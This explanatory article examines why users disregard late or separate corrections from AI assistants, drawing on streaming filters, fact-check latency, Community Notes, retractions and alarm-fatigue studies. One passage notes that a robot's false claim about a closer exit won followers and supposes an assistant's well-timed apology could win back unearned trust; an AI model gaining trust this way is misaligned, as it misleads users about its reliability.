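# Why users disregard late or separate corrections from AI assistants

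## What late and separate corrections are, and why AI assistants produce them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer questions in conversation, usually within seconds. Some of the answers are wrong, and some products check an answer only after the user has it. Suppose an analyst asks an assistant for a country's unemployment rate. The assistant gives 6.4%, and the analyst pastes the figure into a report. Two minutes later, a warning appears in the chat window that the figure is out of date and the current rate is 4.6%. By then the analyst is in another program, writing a paragraph about why unemployment is so high.

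The warning is a correction, meaning any signal that an earlier answer was wrong or doubtful, including a flag, a retraction or a replacement answer. It is late because it arrives after the user has begun to read or use the first answer. It is also separate because it appears apart from the answer it concerns, with the figure now in the report and the warning in the chat. Separate corrections can also appear in side panels, emails and other products.

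Lateness and separateness can occur independently. If the assistant strikes out 6.4% and puts 4.6% in its place while the analyst is still reading, the correction is late but not separate. If the assistant holds its answer until a check has finished, then shows the answer with a warning in a side panel, the correction is separate but not late. The two problems also need different remedies, since a faster check reduces lateness but doesn't move the warning closer to the answer.

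Standing disclaimers are neither late nor separate corrections. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* advises users to double-check what Gemini states about people, and Search Engine Roundtable reported in *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025) that Google was testing a larger, similar notice under its AI-written search summaries. The same wording appears under right and wrong answers, so it doesn't correct any particular error. The analyst would have seen it beside 4.6% as well.

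### Forms in products and prototypes

According to a 2024 Google help page, Gemini's fact check started when the user pressed "Double-check response" under an answer. Google Search then looked for web content that resembled or differed from the answer's statements. Gemini highlighted a statement in green if the search found similar content, and in orange if it found different content or no relevant content. Text without a highlight either made no factual claim or gave the search too little information to check.

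A user who has no doubts has little reason to click, so the analyst with the wrong unemployment rate might never have seen a colour. Orange is also ambiguous because it marks both statements that web pages contradict and statements they don't address, so it will sometimes mark a true statement that few pages discuss. People who meet many of these false alarms, or corrections to right answers, tend to respond less to later alarms (alarm fatigue). *Google Gemini*, a Microsoft design note, says the feature could reduce overreliance, which means acting on an AI system's answer when it is wrong. The note also warns that such measures can backfire and that designers should test them with their actual users. Neither the note nor Google's help page reports a test of this kind for Gemini.

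Google's help index still listed double-checking in May 2026, but the current page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, describes only a Sources button that opens a side panel of links. Users have to compare the answer with the linked sources themselves.

Microsoft's asynchronous filter checks the model's text for policy violations without the user having to click anything. *Content streaming*, Microsoft's guide for developers who build on its Azure OpenAI service, describes two modes. In the default mode, the service collects the text in chunks, filters each chunk and releases what passes. In the asynchronous mode, the service sends the text immediately, word by word, while the filter runs alongside. Microsoft warns that users may therefore see harmful text before the filter signals a violation. It guarantees the signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, which is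 roughly 170 words, or forty seconds of reading. The stream then stops, and Microsoft advises developers to remove the text already on the screen. The developer determines whether the user sees a deletion, a notice or an answer that breaks off.

*Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* (Zarfati, 2023) introduced the mode, which Microsoft at first offered only to customers it had approved. An older version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* documentation still had that restriction and labelled the mode a preview. The mode is now open to all customers. According to Microsoft's list of categories, the filter looks for hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected text and code, and attempts to manipulate the model, so it would not catch a wrong unemployment rate.

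Users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek have seen a late policy check remove text already on the screen. Fortune (2025) reported that the chatbot began to write an account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then replaced it with a stock refusal. The German broadcaster DW saw an answer about Taiwan replaced in the same way within seconds. These replacements are late but not separate, and they are corrections only in a loose sense, because they don't tell a user who has read the deleted text whether it was true.

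OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* describes a tool that compares a model's output with documents the developer supplies. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* explains that if the developer also turns on streaming, checks run while the text is being sent to the user, so the result can arrive after the user has read the claim.

*Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that shortens the delay before a correction to a second or two. In this system, built for devices such as smartwatches and smart glasses, a tiny model on the device writes the first four to eight words of an answer, and a far larger model in the cloud continues the sentence. The opening words cannot be withdrawn, so when they are false or incoherent, the larger model has to repair them in front of the reader. It repaired 3.7% of four-word openings, 8.4% of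 eight-word openings and 16.4% of sixteen-word openings.

Cheng and colleagues ran a small user test in which fifteen people ranked three styles of repair: a sentence that began with "Correction:", a smooth change of direction, and a joke. They liked the explicit correction least. The test measured only preference, not whether readers of the smooth version noticed that the opening had been wrong, so people may be most likely to miss a correction in the style they like best.

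### Why the check finishes after the answer

Assistants show text as the model produces it, and checking claims takes longer than producing them. A developer can choose to hold the text until it has been checked. By default, OpenAI completes every check before the user sees anything, and Amazon's Bedrock service scans each chunk before releasing it, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Both companies also offer a faster mode that doesn't wait for the checks, and both warn that unsuitable text may appear before the checks finish.

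Checking a response while it streams is awkward. OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* cautions developers that partial text may be harder to evaluate. For example, whether "Unemployment stood at 6.4%" is true may depend on the year that comes next in the sentence.

A policy filter sorts text into categories, which a classifier can do quickly. Factual checks need more steps. Most checkers of long answers split the answer into verifiable units, retrieve outside evidence and combine the verdicts, a pattern *ElementCheck* (2026) finds across the methods it compares. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) counts the steps in one such checker, VeriScore. For an average answer, with 14 sentences and 23 checkable claims, VeriScore makes 14 model calls to extract the claims, one per sentence, then 23 web searches and 23 model calls to compare each claim with the search results. These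 60 calls take about 100 seconds. The extraction model also reads the whole answer along with each sentence to tell what "it" or "that year" refers to, so VeriScore cannot start checking until the answer is complete.

Engineering can shorten the delay considerably. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, report that the original VeriScore took two minutes per answer. They cut this to under five seconds by sending all the sentences to the extraction model in one batch, running the searches in parallel, and spreading the work over a pool of copies of a large model. Rajendhran and colleagues trained one small model to extract and judge all the claims in a single pass, which made the procedure 6.6 times faster and would turn 100 seconds into about 15. However, with the kind of search results it uses in practice, the small model agreed with VeriScore on 66%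 of claims, disagreed on 17.6% and missed 15%.

Both teams wanted quick scores for training and evaluating models, not warnings for users, and their figures cover only the computation. At an ordinary reading speed of four words a second, a person reads 20 words in five seconds and 480 in two minutes, which is more than the average answer in Rajendhran and colleagues' data. A two-minute check will therefore often end after the reader has finished and moved on.

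### Five steps from correction to action

Uptake is the share of valid corrections that change what the user does. To count towards it, a correction has to arrive in time (A), be noticed (N), be believed (B), replace the first answer in the user's later reasoning (R), and lead to action (D). If action requires all the earlier steps, uptake is a product of conditional probabilities:

Uptake = P(A) × P(N | A) × P(B | A, N) × P(R | A, N, B) × P(D | A, N, B, R)

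The vertical bar means "given that", so P(N | A) is the probability that the user notices a correction, given that it arrived in time. The table works through the analyst's case with illustrative numbers, not measurements of any product.

| Step | What it takes in the analyst's case | Illustrative probability | Share of corrections still on course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives in time | The warning appears before the report goes out | 0.8 | 0.80 |
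| Noticed | The analyst sees it while working in another program | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Believed | The analyst accepts 4.6% over 6.4% | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Replaces the first answer | The analyst stops reasoning from high unemployment | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| Acted on | The analyst changes the figure and the paragraph built on it | 0.8 | 0.25 |

Replacement has its own row in the table because people often keep reasoning from a claim they know has been retracted, a tendency psychologists call the continued influence effect. For example, the analyst could accept the new rate but keep the explanation written for the old one.

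Each step in the table loses at most three in ten corrections, but together the steps lose three quarters of them. Fixing only one step has a limited effect. Uptake would rise from 0.25 to 0.36 if the analyst noticed every warning that arrived in time, or to 0.31 if the analyst instead believed every warning they noticed.

It is easy to overlook the conditions in the formula. Multiplying a rate of noticing from one study by a rate of belief from another could give a badly wrong result, because the people who notice a warning may be the ones who already had doubts, and they may believe it more readily than everyone else would. The formula also leaves out cases where a correction takes effect without being believed. An analyst might delete the figure as a precaution while still thinking it right, and an assistant that erases its own answer can prevent its use. Where such cases are common, the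 product understates uptake.

High compliance is also not the same as high uptake, because uptake counts only valid corrections. A user who disregards a false alarm keeps an answer that was already right.

### Belief, trust and action

Researchers have at least three ways to test whether a correction worked, and the results may conflict. They can ask the analyst what the unemployment rate is (belief), ask how much the analyst trusts the assistant (stated trust), or check the figure in the report (action). If the analyst answers "4.6%" but has left 6.4% in the report, the correction counts as a success on belief and a failure on action.

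*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is a user's subjective attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour, and argues for treating reliance separately. The two are loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated trust in an AI system correlated with their tendency to follow its advice at r = 0.425, so differences in stated trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in following. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier work in which features of the task changed how far people relied on advice without a corresponding change in the trust they reported.

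The widest gap between how people rate an assistant and how often they follow it comes from Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with an assistant, and then answered those five again. They rated an assistant that had been wrong every time at 2.5 out of 7, but still followed it on 61% of final trials. The choice of questions may partly explain this. In two of the four experiments, the final question was the one the participant had felt least sure about, and someone with no firm view may take a hint even from an adviser they distrust. The experiments tested advice, not corrections of an earlier answer, but they suggest that a fall in an assistant's ratings after a warning is weak evidence that its users will stop pasting its figures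 into their reports.

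## Whether the correction arrives while it can still be used

In the worked example, the analyst's warning had a 0.8 chance of arriving in time. The real chance depends on how long the check takes and how long the user takes to act on the answer.

### The race between the check and the user

Suppose the time users take to act on an answer follows an exponential distribution with mean m. A user who hasn't acted yet then has the same chance of acting in the next second, however long the answer has been on the screen. After t seconds, a share e^(−t/m) of users still haven't acted, so a correction from a check that takes t seconds reaches that share in time.

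If users take 60 seconds on average to act, a five-second check reaches e^(−5/60), or 92%, of them before they do. A two-minute check reaches e^(−120/60), or 14%. Chen and colleagues re-engineered the VeriScore checker, cutting its time from about two minutes to about five seconds. To reach 90% of users, a check has to finish within about a tenth of the average time they take to act, or six seconds in this example.

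The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful because users need time to find the figure before they can paste it. *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) simulates conversations in which an assistant keeps thinking while the user composes a reply, and it models the user's time as a fixed delay plus typing time. Users also differ, since some copy the first number they see and others study the whole answer. The table compares three timing patterns, each with a mean of 60 seconds.

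| Time the check takes | Constant rate | 30 seconds of reading, then a constant rate | Half of users average 10 seconds, half 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 92% | 100% | 78% |
| 15 seconds | 78% | 100% | 55% |
| 60 seconds | 37% | 37% | 29% |
| 120 seconds | 14% | 5% | 17% |

The two-minute check does badly under all three patterns. The estimates for fast checks vary much more from pattern to pattern. A 15-second check reaches everyone in time if they all read for half a minute first, but only 55% of them if half are hasty.

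The average time before users act also depends on which action counts. The analyst may paste the figure after a minute but send the report after an hour. If users take an hour on average to send their work, a correction from a two-minute check arrives before 97% of them have sent it, although they may have to remove the figure and rewrite whatever they based on it.

There are few measurements of how long users take to act on an AI answer. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) provides the nearest substitute, the time people took to reply in chat dialogues. In one set of experiments, they averaged 15 seconds in simple dialogues and 28 seconds in complex ones. If users took the same average times to act on answers, with a constant chance of acting each second, a five-second check would reach 72% of them in time in simple dialogues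 and 83% in complex ones. A two-minute check would reach about 1% at most. But longer replies took more time, so part of each interval was typing. A user who copies a figure skips the typing but may have to open another program.

### What it costs to hold the answer

A developer can keep a correction from arriving too late by holding the answer until the check has finished. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to such waits, though nothing was checked during them. They gave 240 US adults a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model and three tasks that involved either creating text or giving advice. The chatbot began its answers after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the participant's group, and then produced text at the same speed for everyone.

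The length of the wait had no significant effect on what people did. They sent about as many prompts after long delays as after short ones, and copied and pasted about as often. The researchers planned the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one.

Participants did rate the slower chatbots' answers as more thoughtful, with averages on a seven-point scale of 5.76 after two-second waits, 6.09 after nine seconds and 6.11 after twenty. They rated usefulness higher at nine seconds (6.44) than at two (6.19), while the twenty-second group didn't differ significantly from either. Trust ratings didn't change significantly. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and only 7% described it as frustrating or disruptive.

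On this evidence, users would probably tolerate a 15-second wait, which is roughly what Rajendhran and colleagues' one-pass checker would need. The experiment didn't test waits of 100 seconds or two minutes. The wait for a factual check is also longer than the check itself, because a checker like VeriScore can't start until the answer is complete. The experimental chatbot wrote 25 tokens a second, and a token is about three quarters of an English word. At that speed a 300-word answer takes 16 seconds to write, so even a five-second check would delay the first word by 21 seconds, though a faster model would shorten the delay.

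Tan and colleagues paid participants to finish the tasks, which gave impatient people a reason to stay. Someone with a quick question and another assistant open might not wait 20 seconds, so a developer would still have to decide which answers are worth delaying.

Slower responses got higher ratings even though every group used the same model, which did no extra checking during the longer waits. A product could therefore seem more thoughtful just by pausing, without being more accurate. NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, a summary of the experiment for general readers, raises the possibility that people will trust slower systems too much. Trust ratings didn't change, which is somewhat reassuring, but the experiment didn't test whether participants would accept more wrong answers after a long wait.

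The same experiment could help supply the missing measurement. Its logs record the time of each prompt and each copy, so someone could use them to estimate how long people had an answer before they copied from it. Tan and colleagues have released the anonymised data.

### Corrections that never reach the person who saw the error

A separate correction can fail to reach the user even when it is issued quickly. Researchers have measured this mainly outside AI, on social media and in scientific publishing, where both the error and its correction are public.

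Volunteers on X, formerly Twitter, write short corrections, called Community Notes, to misleading posts. X displays a note under the post only after contributors with different rating histories have rated it helpful. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) followed 237,677 posts that had received notes between October 2022 and June 2024. X displayed only 10.1% of the notes. The displayed notes appeared a median of 18.1 hours and a mean of 61.4 hours after the post, but a post collected half of the reposts it got in its first 36 hours within 6.25 hours on average.

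Chuai and colleagues compared changes in reposting between posts that had displayed notes and similar posts that hadn't. Once displayed, notes reduced later reposts by 62%. The reduction grew from 39% in the first hour after display to 68% by the twelfth. Notes also worked better when they appeared earlier. Those displayed four to eight hours after the post reduced later reposts by 68%, compared with 46% for those displayed after 20 to 24 hours.

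If reposting declines exponentially with a half-life of 6.25 hours, only 13% of reposts are still to come after 18.1 hours. A note that reduced those by 62% would prevent about 8% of all reposts. This is a rough estimate because it mixes averages from different posts, and 62% is probably too high for a note that late. Still, the estimate suggests that Community Notes fail mostly because they arrive late, not because users disregard them.

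Other measurements of the delay are similar. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) gives a median of 14.3 hours between a misleading post and its published note. For health-related notes, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours to the first note and another 7.2 hours to a verdict on whether it was helpful. Almost 88% of those notes never received enough ratings for a verdict, so readers never saw them.

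AI writers have since supported 86% growth in the notes that X displays, mostly on posts for which no person had proposed one, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). People still rate every note before it appears, so faster writing removes only part of the delay. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) lists speed among the system's persistent problems. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that the system also failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the US midterm elections, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources.

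Someone who reads a post in its first hour won't see a note added in the eighteenth hour unless something brings them back to the post. Elon Musk, X's owner, announced in July 2026 that X would send users direct messages about Community Notes updates. Hutchinson (2026) observed in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates* that this appeared to duplicate an existing procedure.

Professional fact-checks often appear further from the error, because fact-checkers publish most of them on their own websites. Chuai and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which more than half of US adults had never visited a fact-checking site, so a correction published only on such a site could not have reached them directly. That figure covers adults in general, though, and doesn't measure how many readers of a particular false story also read its fact-check.

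Retraction notices, which journals publish to withdraw papers, also often fail to change how people use the original. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) examined 13,252 passages, mostly single sentences, that cited retracted biomedical papers after the year of retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, a review of one biomedical field, found that 621 of the 792 retracted articles with citations (78%) were cited at least once after retraction.

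Some authors who cite a retracted paper without acknowledging the retraction may know about it, and others may have saved the paper before the journal withdrew it. Publicity seems to help. Hsiao and Schneider cite an earlier study of Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper, which linked the MMR vaccine to autism. The journal partly retracted the paper in 2004 and fully in 2010. Authors acknowledged the retraction in 38% of citations from 2005 to 2010, and in 72% from 2011 to 2018.

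An AI assistant's provider has an advantage over a journal or a fact-checker because it usually knows which conversation contained the wrong answer and can put the correction there. But the correction won't reach a user who never reopens the conversation, or people who got the answer second-hand, such as the readers of the analyst's report. Hsiao and Schneider describe a similar case in science, in which researchers traced a retracted paper through the papers that cited it. Of 161 papers that cited those papers, 23 relied on the retracted paper's information without citing it, so their authors may never have looked at the page with the retraction notice.

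### Moments when people respond

Even a correction that arrives before the user acts may come when the user is too busy to deal with it. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues studied this with computer security messages in *More Harm Than Good?* (2016). In their first experiment, 24 people learned which software permissions were malicious, then accepted or rejected permission requests while in a brain scanner. When a request appeared while they were holding a seven-digit code in memory, they responded against their training 22.9% of the time. The rate fell to 8.8% when the request came just after they had recalled the code, and was 7.4% when they had no code to remember. The last two rates didn't differ significantly, so briefly postponing the request removed almost all the harm from the interruption.

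The second experiment, designed with Google engineers, was closer to ordinary computer use. Jenkins and colleagues asked 856 people to watch a 30-second video, summarise it on a website and copy a confirmation code to another page. At one of nine moments, a message from the Chrome browser offered to remove unwanted software. It stayed on the screen until the participant answered it or closed the page. The researchers counted the message as ignored if the participant clicked neither button.

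| When the message appeared | Participants who ignored it |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a page to load | 22% |
| Waiting for the website to process the video | 24% |
| After the video | 44% |
| When the first page loaded | 45% |
| Switching to another website | 46% |
| Moving the mouse to close the window | 74% |
| Typing the summary | 78% |
| During the video | 79% |
| Copying the confirmation code | 87% |

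The differences are large. Participants who saw the message at quieter moments also moved the mouse more slowly and less directly, which the researchers interpret as a sign of more thought. According to BYU's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* (2016), the developers of the Chrome tool planned to improve its timing.

A correction in a chat differs from these messages in two ways: it concerns the user's own task, so a busy user may be more willing to read it, and it often can't wait. If the assistant holds its warning until the analyst has finished pasting, the analyst may pay more attention to it, but the wrong figure is already in the report. Showing the correction when the user is already waiting partly avoids this conflict. For example, the analyst could see it while the assistant prepares its next answer, but only if the analyst asks another question.

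Interruption may also make people comply when they shouldn't. Williams tested genuine and fraudulent update messages and found that people were more likely to accept the fraudulent ones when the messages interrupted a demanding memory task. A busy user might likewise accept a false alarm that they would question if they had more time.

Experiments with collision warnings in cars suggest that lateness can also reduce people's trust in the warning system. *The effect of alarm timing on driver behaviour* (Abe and Richardson, 2004) compared early, middle and late alarms about an imminent collision in a driving simulator. Early alarms produced the most timely response. Drivers trusted late alarms least, and their trust fell when the alarm sounded after they had started to brake. *Alarm timing, trust and driver expectation for forward collision warning systems* (Abe and Richardson, 2005) tested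 different driving conditions and found that the promptness of the alarm influenced trust more than the improvement in braking did. *The impact of trust on driver response to forward collision warning systems* (Abe, 2005) found that a late alarm could even delay braking when the driver was following the car in front at a long distance.

The loss of trust carried over to later alarms. In *The influence of alarm timing on driver response to collision warning systems*, Abe and Richardson (2006) gave simulator drivers either early or late alarms, then made the system fail. Drivers used to late alarms were reluctant to respond to a false alarm and weren't affected by a missing one, while those used to early alarms tended to respond to the false alarm and reacted late when the expected alarm didn't come. Early alarms brought quicker responses but also made drivers more dependent on the system.

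Drivers can see the car ahead, so a late alarm warns them of a danger they may already have noticed. A chat user usually can't see that an unemployment rate is wrong, so a correction may still be news to them an hour later. A late alarm is most like a chat warning that appears after the user has already found the mistake. If this happened often, users might discount the assistant's warnings as the drivers did, but the driving experiments can't show how quickly.

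Robot experiments have compared a message given right after a mistake with one given at the next decision. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) analysed data from 319 of the 480 people they recruited online. A robot guided each participant to a meeting room in a simulated office, in most conditions by a roundabout route. A fire alarm then sounded, and participants had 30 seconds to find an exit and could choose whether to follow the robot. When the robot gave no message, 71% of participants followed it if it had earlier taken the direct route, compared with 24% if it had taken the detour.

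An apology or a promise to do better had no significant effect when the robot gave it right after the detour. When the robot gave it during the emergency, participants followed the robot about as often as they followed the efficient one. The difference between the two timings was significant for the promise but not for the apology (p = 0.089).

Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, repeated the comparison in a study of 558 people that also varied other conditions. After an early message, 23% followed the robot, compared with 70% after a late one. Without an emergency, the rates were 42% and 50%, which didn't differ significantly. The advantage of a later message may therefore depend on urgency, which most chats lack. Both teams excluded participants who couldn't identify the robot's message afterwards, including 234 of the 558 in the second study. The results therefore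 describe people who noticed and remembered the message, and they are weak evidence about warnings that users might overlook.

The robots' messages also differed from corrections in that they were meant to make people rely on the robot again, which they could do without being true. In one condition of Robinette and colleagues' experiment, the robot claimed its exit was closer, and significantly more participants followed it, although the two exits were about equally far away. An assistant that apologised just before its next answer might likewise win back trust it hadn't earned.

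The robot results suggest repeating the warning when the user is about to rely on the answer, for example when the analyst copies the figure. But in Jenkins and colleagues' experiment, copying was the worst time to show a message. Relevance may explain the difference, because the Chrome message had nothing to do with the confirmation code, while the robot's message concerned the choice the participant was facing. A warning about the copied figure would also be relevant, but neither experiment tested one.

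## How false alarms and repetition make people stop responding

Even a well-timed warning may fail if the user has stopped paying attention to warnings. Suppose the analyst has had twenty this week and found nothing wrong after nineteen of them. The analyst will probably pay less attention to the next one, even if it is valid. How soon users stop paying attention depends partly on how many corrections are false alarms, and even a good checker can produce mostly false alarms.

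### The share of corrections that are valid

A checker's positive predictive value is the share of its corrections that are valid. It depends on three rates: the share of answers that are wrong (e), the share of wrong answers that the checker flags, called its hit rate (h), and the share of right answers that it flags, called its false-alarm rate (f). Valid corrections make up eh of all answers, and false alarms make up (1 − e)f, so:

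Positive predictive value = eh / (eh + (1 − e)f)

Suppose 5% of an assistant's answers are wrong, and its checker flags 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker flags 45 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones, so only 45 of its 140 corrections (32%) are valid.

Now suppose the developer improves the assistant so that only 1% of its answers are wrong, and keeps the same checker. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker flags 9 of the 10 wrong ones and 99 of the 990 right ones. Only 8% of its corrections are now valid. The checker is as accurate as before, but it has far fewer errors to find and slightly more right answers to flag by mistake. To get the share of valid corrections back to 32%, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1.9%.

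| Share of answers that are wrong | Valid corrections if the checker flags 10% of right answers | Valid corrections if it flags 1% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% |

The table assumes a constant hit rate of 90%. A better assistant's remaining errors may be subtler, which would lower the hit rate and make the problem worse. But its right answers may also be easier to confirm, which would help.

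If a checker judges each claim separately, longer answers are more likely to get a false flag. VeriScore checks an average of 23 claims per answer. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will put at least one false flag on 21% of answers that contain 23 true claims. To flag no more than 10% of such answers, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one true claim in 200.

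A correction with an 8% chance of being valid may still be worth checking. If checking a figure takes a minute, it is worthwhile on average when using a wrong figure would be worse than losing 12 minutes. At 32%, the threshold is about three minutes. An error in a published report is probably worse than losing 12 minutes, but an error in the answer to an idle question may be less bad than losing three, so some users who ignore corrections are behaving sensibly.

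### Discounting, habituation and overload

People may stop responding because earlier alarms were wrong. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The others answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

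Discounting an unreliable alarm is reasonable, but matching is a poor way to do it. If 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, someone who always responds is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75% of alarms is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Matching would be especially harmful with the improved assistant above, because a user who acted on 8% of its corrections and couldn't tell which were valid would act on only 8% of the valid ones.

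Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, and it can happen even if every warning is valid. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) includes a three-week field experiment with permission warnings for phone apps. People heeded the warnings less and less when they always looked the same, but the decline was smaller when the warnings changed their appearance.

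Overload occurs when people have more to process than they can manage. A user who trusts the checker and hasn't tired of its messages may still skip some if ten arrive during an hour of hard work.

For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, who described both habituation and overload. Some closed familiar alerts without taking in the content, and one compared this to whack-a-mole. Others read the alerts but found interpreting them tiring. A mistake could make a doctor pay attention again for a while, but the habit of dismissing alerts tended to return.

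Distrust, habituation and overload have different remedies. A more accurate checker gives users less reason to discount its corrections, varying how corrections look slows habituation, and sending fewer messages reduces overload. But a drop in responses doesn't by itself show which of these is the cause, and a checker that issues many false alarms in identical boxes could produce all three.

### What users infer from silence

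Users can also draw conclusions when a checker raises no alarm. In *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings*, Meyer (2004) distinguished compliance, which is responding to an alarm, from reliance, which is trusting that all is well when there is no alarm. (This sense of "reliance" is narrower than acting on an AI system's answer.) One might expect false alarms to weaken only compliance, and missed errors to weaken only reliance.

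In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students perform a tracking task while monitoring a system with the help of an automated aid. When the aid tended to miss problems, students appeared to trust its silence less, but not its alarms. When it tended to give false alarms, they responded less to its alarms and also trusted its silence less. False alarms hurt overall performance more than misses did.

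If this carries over to AI assistants, false alarms would make users doubt the answers that the checker hadn't flagged. That would usually be a mistake. In the example with 5% of answers wrong, the checker leaves 860 of 1,000 answers unflagged, and only five of those are wrong. An unflagged answer is therefore very likely to be right, even though two thirds of the checker's corrections are false alarms.

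False alarms don't always make people miss true ones. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined nearly 500 alerts about possible mid-air conflicts at five US control centres. About 45% of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts overall, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored more true ones or responded more slowly. Like the drivers in the collision-warning experiments, controllers could often see the danger and acted before the alert, which chat users usually can't do.

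### Monitor alarms in hospitals

Hospital monitors sound alarms more often than any chat user is likely to experience. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that counted about 820 alarms a day for each adult intensive-care patient, or one every 105 seconds. It also cites findings that over 80% of alarms need no action.

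Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) tested whether alarms that need no action slow nurses down, in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*. They filmed 36 nurses' patients for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. When an alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, nurses took longer to respond if the patient had produced more needless alarms in the previous two hours.

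This was an observational study, so the needless alarms may not have caused the delay. A patient who sets off many alarms may also create more work, and Bonafide and colleagues called for studies that take workload into account. A nurse may also have learned that a particular child's sensor was unreliable and sensibly given its alarms less weight.

A larger study by the same group, *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital* (2017), suggests that nurses respond faster to some alarms than others. Only 0.5% of 11,745 alarms needed action. The typical response took about ten minutes, but nurses reached a child in just over a minute when the alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm. They also responded about twice as fast when an earlier alarm for the same child had required intervention. Responses slowed by 15% with each hour of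 the shift, which could reflect fatigue, a growing backlog or both.

*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) also reports selective responses. The researchers used cameras in the private rooms of ten premature infants, where 5,967 critical alarms occurred in 99 days of monitoring. The nurses received every critical alarm on a handheld device, but when no nurse was already in the room, one entered within 90 seconds for only 26% of alarms.

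Most of the alarms were brief. The most common kind, for low blood oxygen, lasted a median of 10 seconds, while nurses who came within the 90 seconds took a median of 55, so many alarms would have ended before anyone could arrive. Nurses were more likely to come for longer alarms and for a slow heartbeat, and they responded faster to unstable infants than to chronically ill ones. In a questionnaire, most of the unit's nurses rated critical alarms as clinically relevant, but only 23% said they went straight to the room.

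The hospital evidence supports a link between needless alarms and slow responses, but it doesn't show that nurses become indifferent to every alarm. They can judge which alarms matter from the alarm's type, its duration and what they know about the patient. A chat user can do something similar only if the correction gives comparable clues, such as which claim was wrong and how serious the error is.

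### Prescribing alerts and what an override means

Software alerts to doctors resemble an assistant's corrections more than monitor alarms do, because the alerts comment on a decision the reader is making. Xie, Liu and He (2026) argue in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* that these alerts and monitor alarms need to be treated separately because they have different sources and call for different actions.

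In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate overload from habituation. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians. About a quarter of the drug alerts and a third of the reminders about recommended care were repeats for the same patient within a year. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit, and 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats.

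The clinicians' workload, measured by visits and patients, had no detectable effect on acceptance. Acceptance of newly introduced reminders also didn't decline over time, although the researchers had expected a decline if clinicians were becoming habituated. The number of competing messages therefore seems to have mattered more than the length of exposure. The lower acceptance of repeated reminders may not be due to fatigue, because a clinician who had a good reason to refuse a reminder in March will probably refuse it again in June.

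Doctors override many alerts, continuing with the original order. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025) cite override rates of 49% to 96% for alerts in general. In their own study, doctors overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts issued between 2020 and 2024. These alerts concerned painkillers such as ibuprofen for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs.

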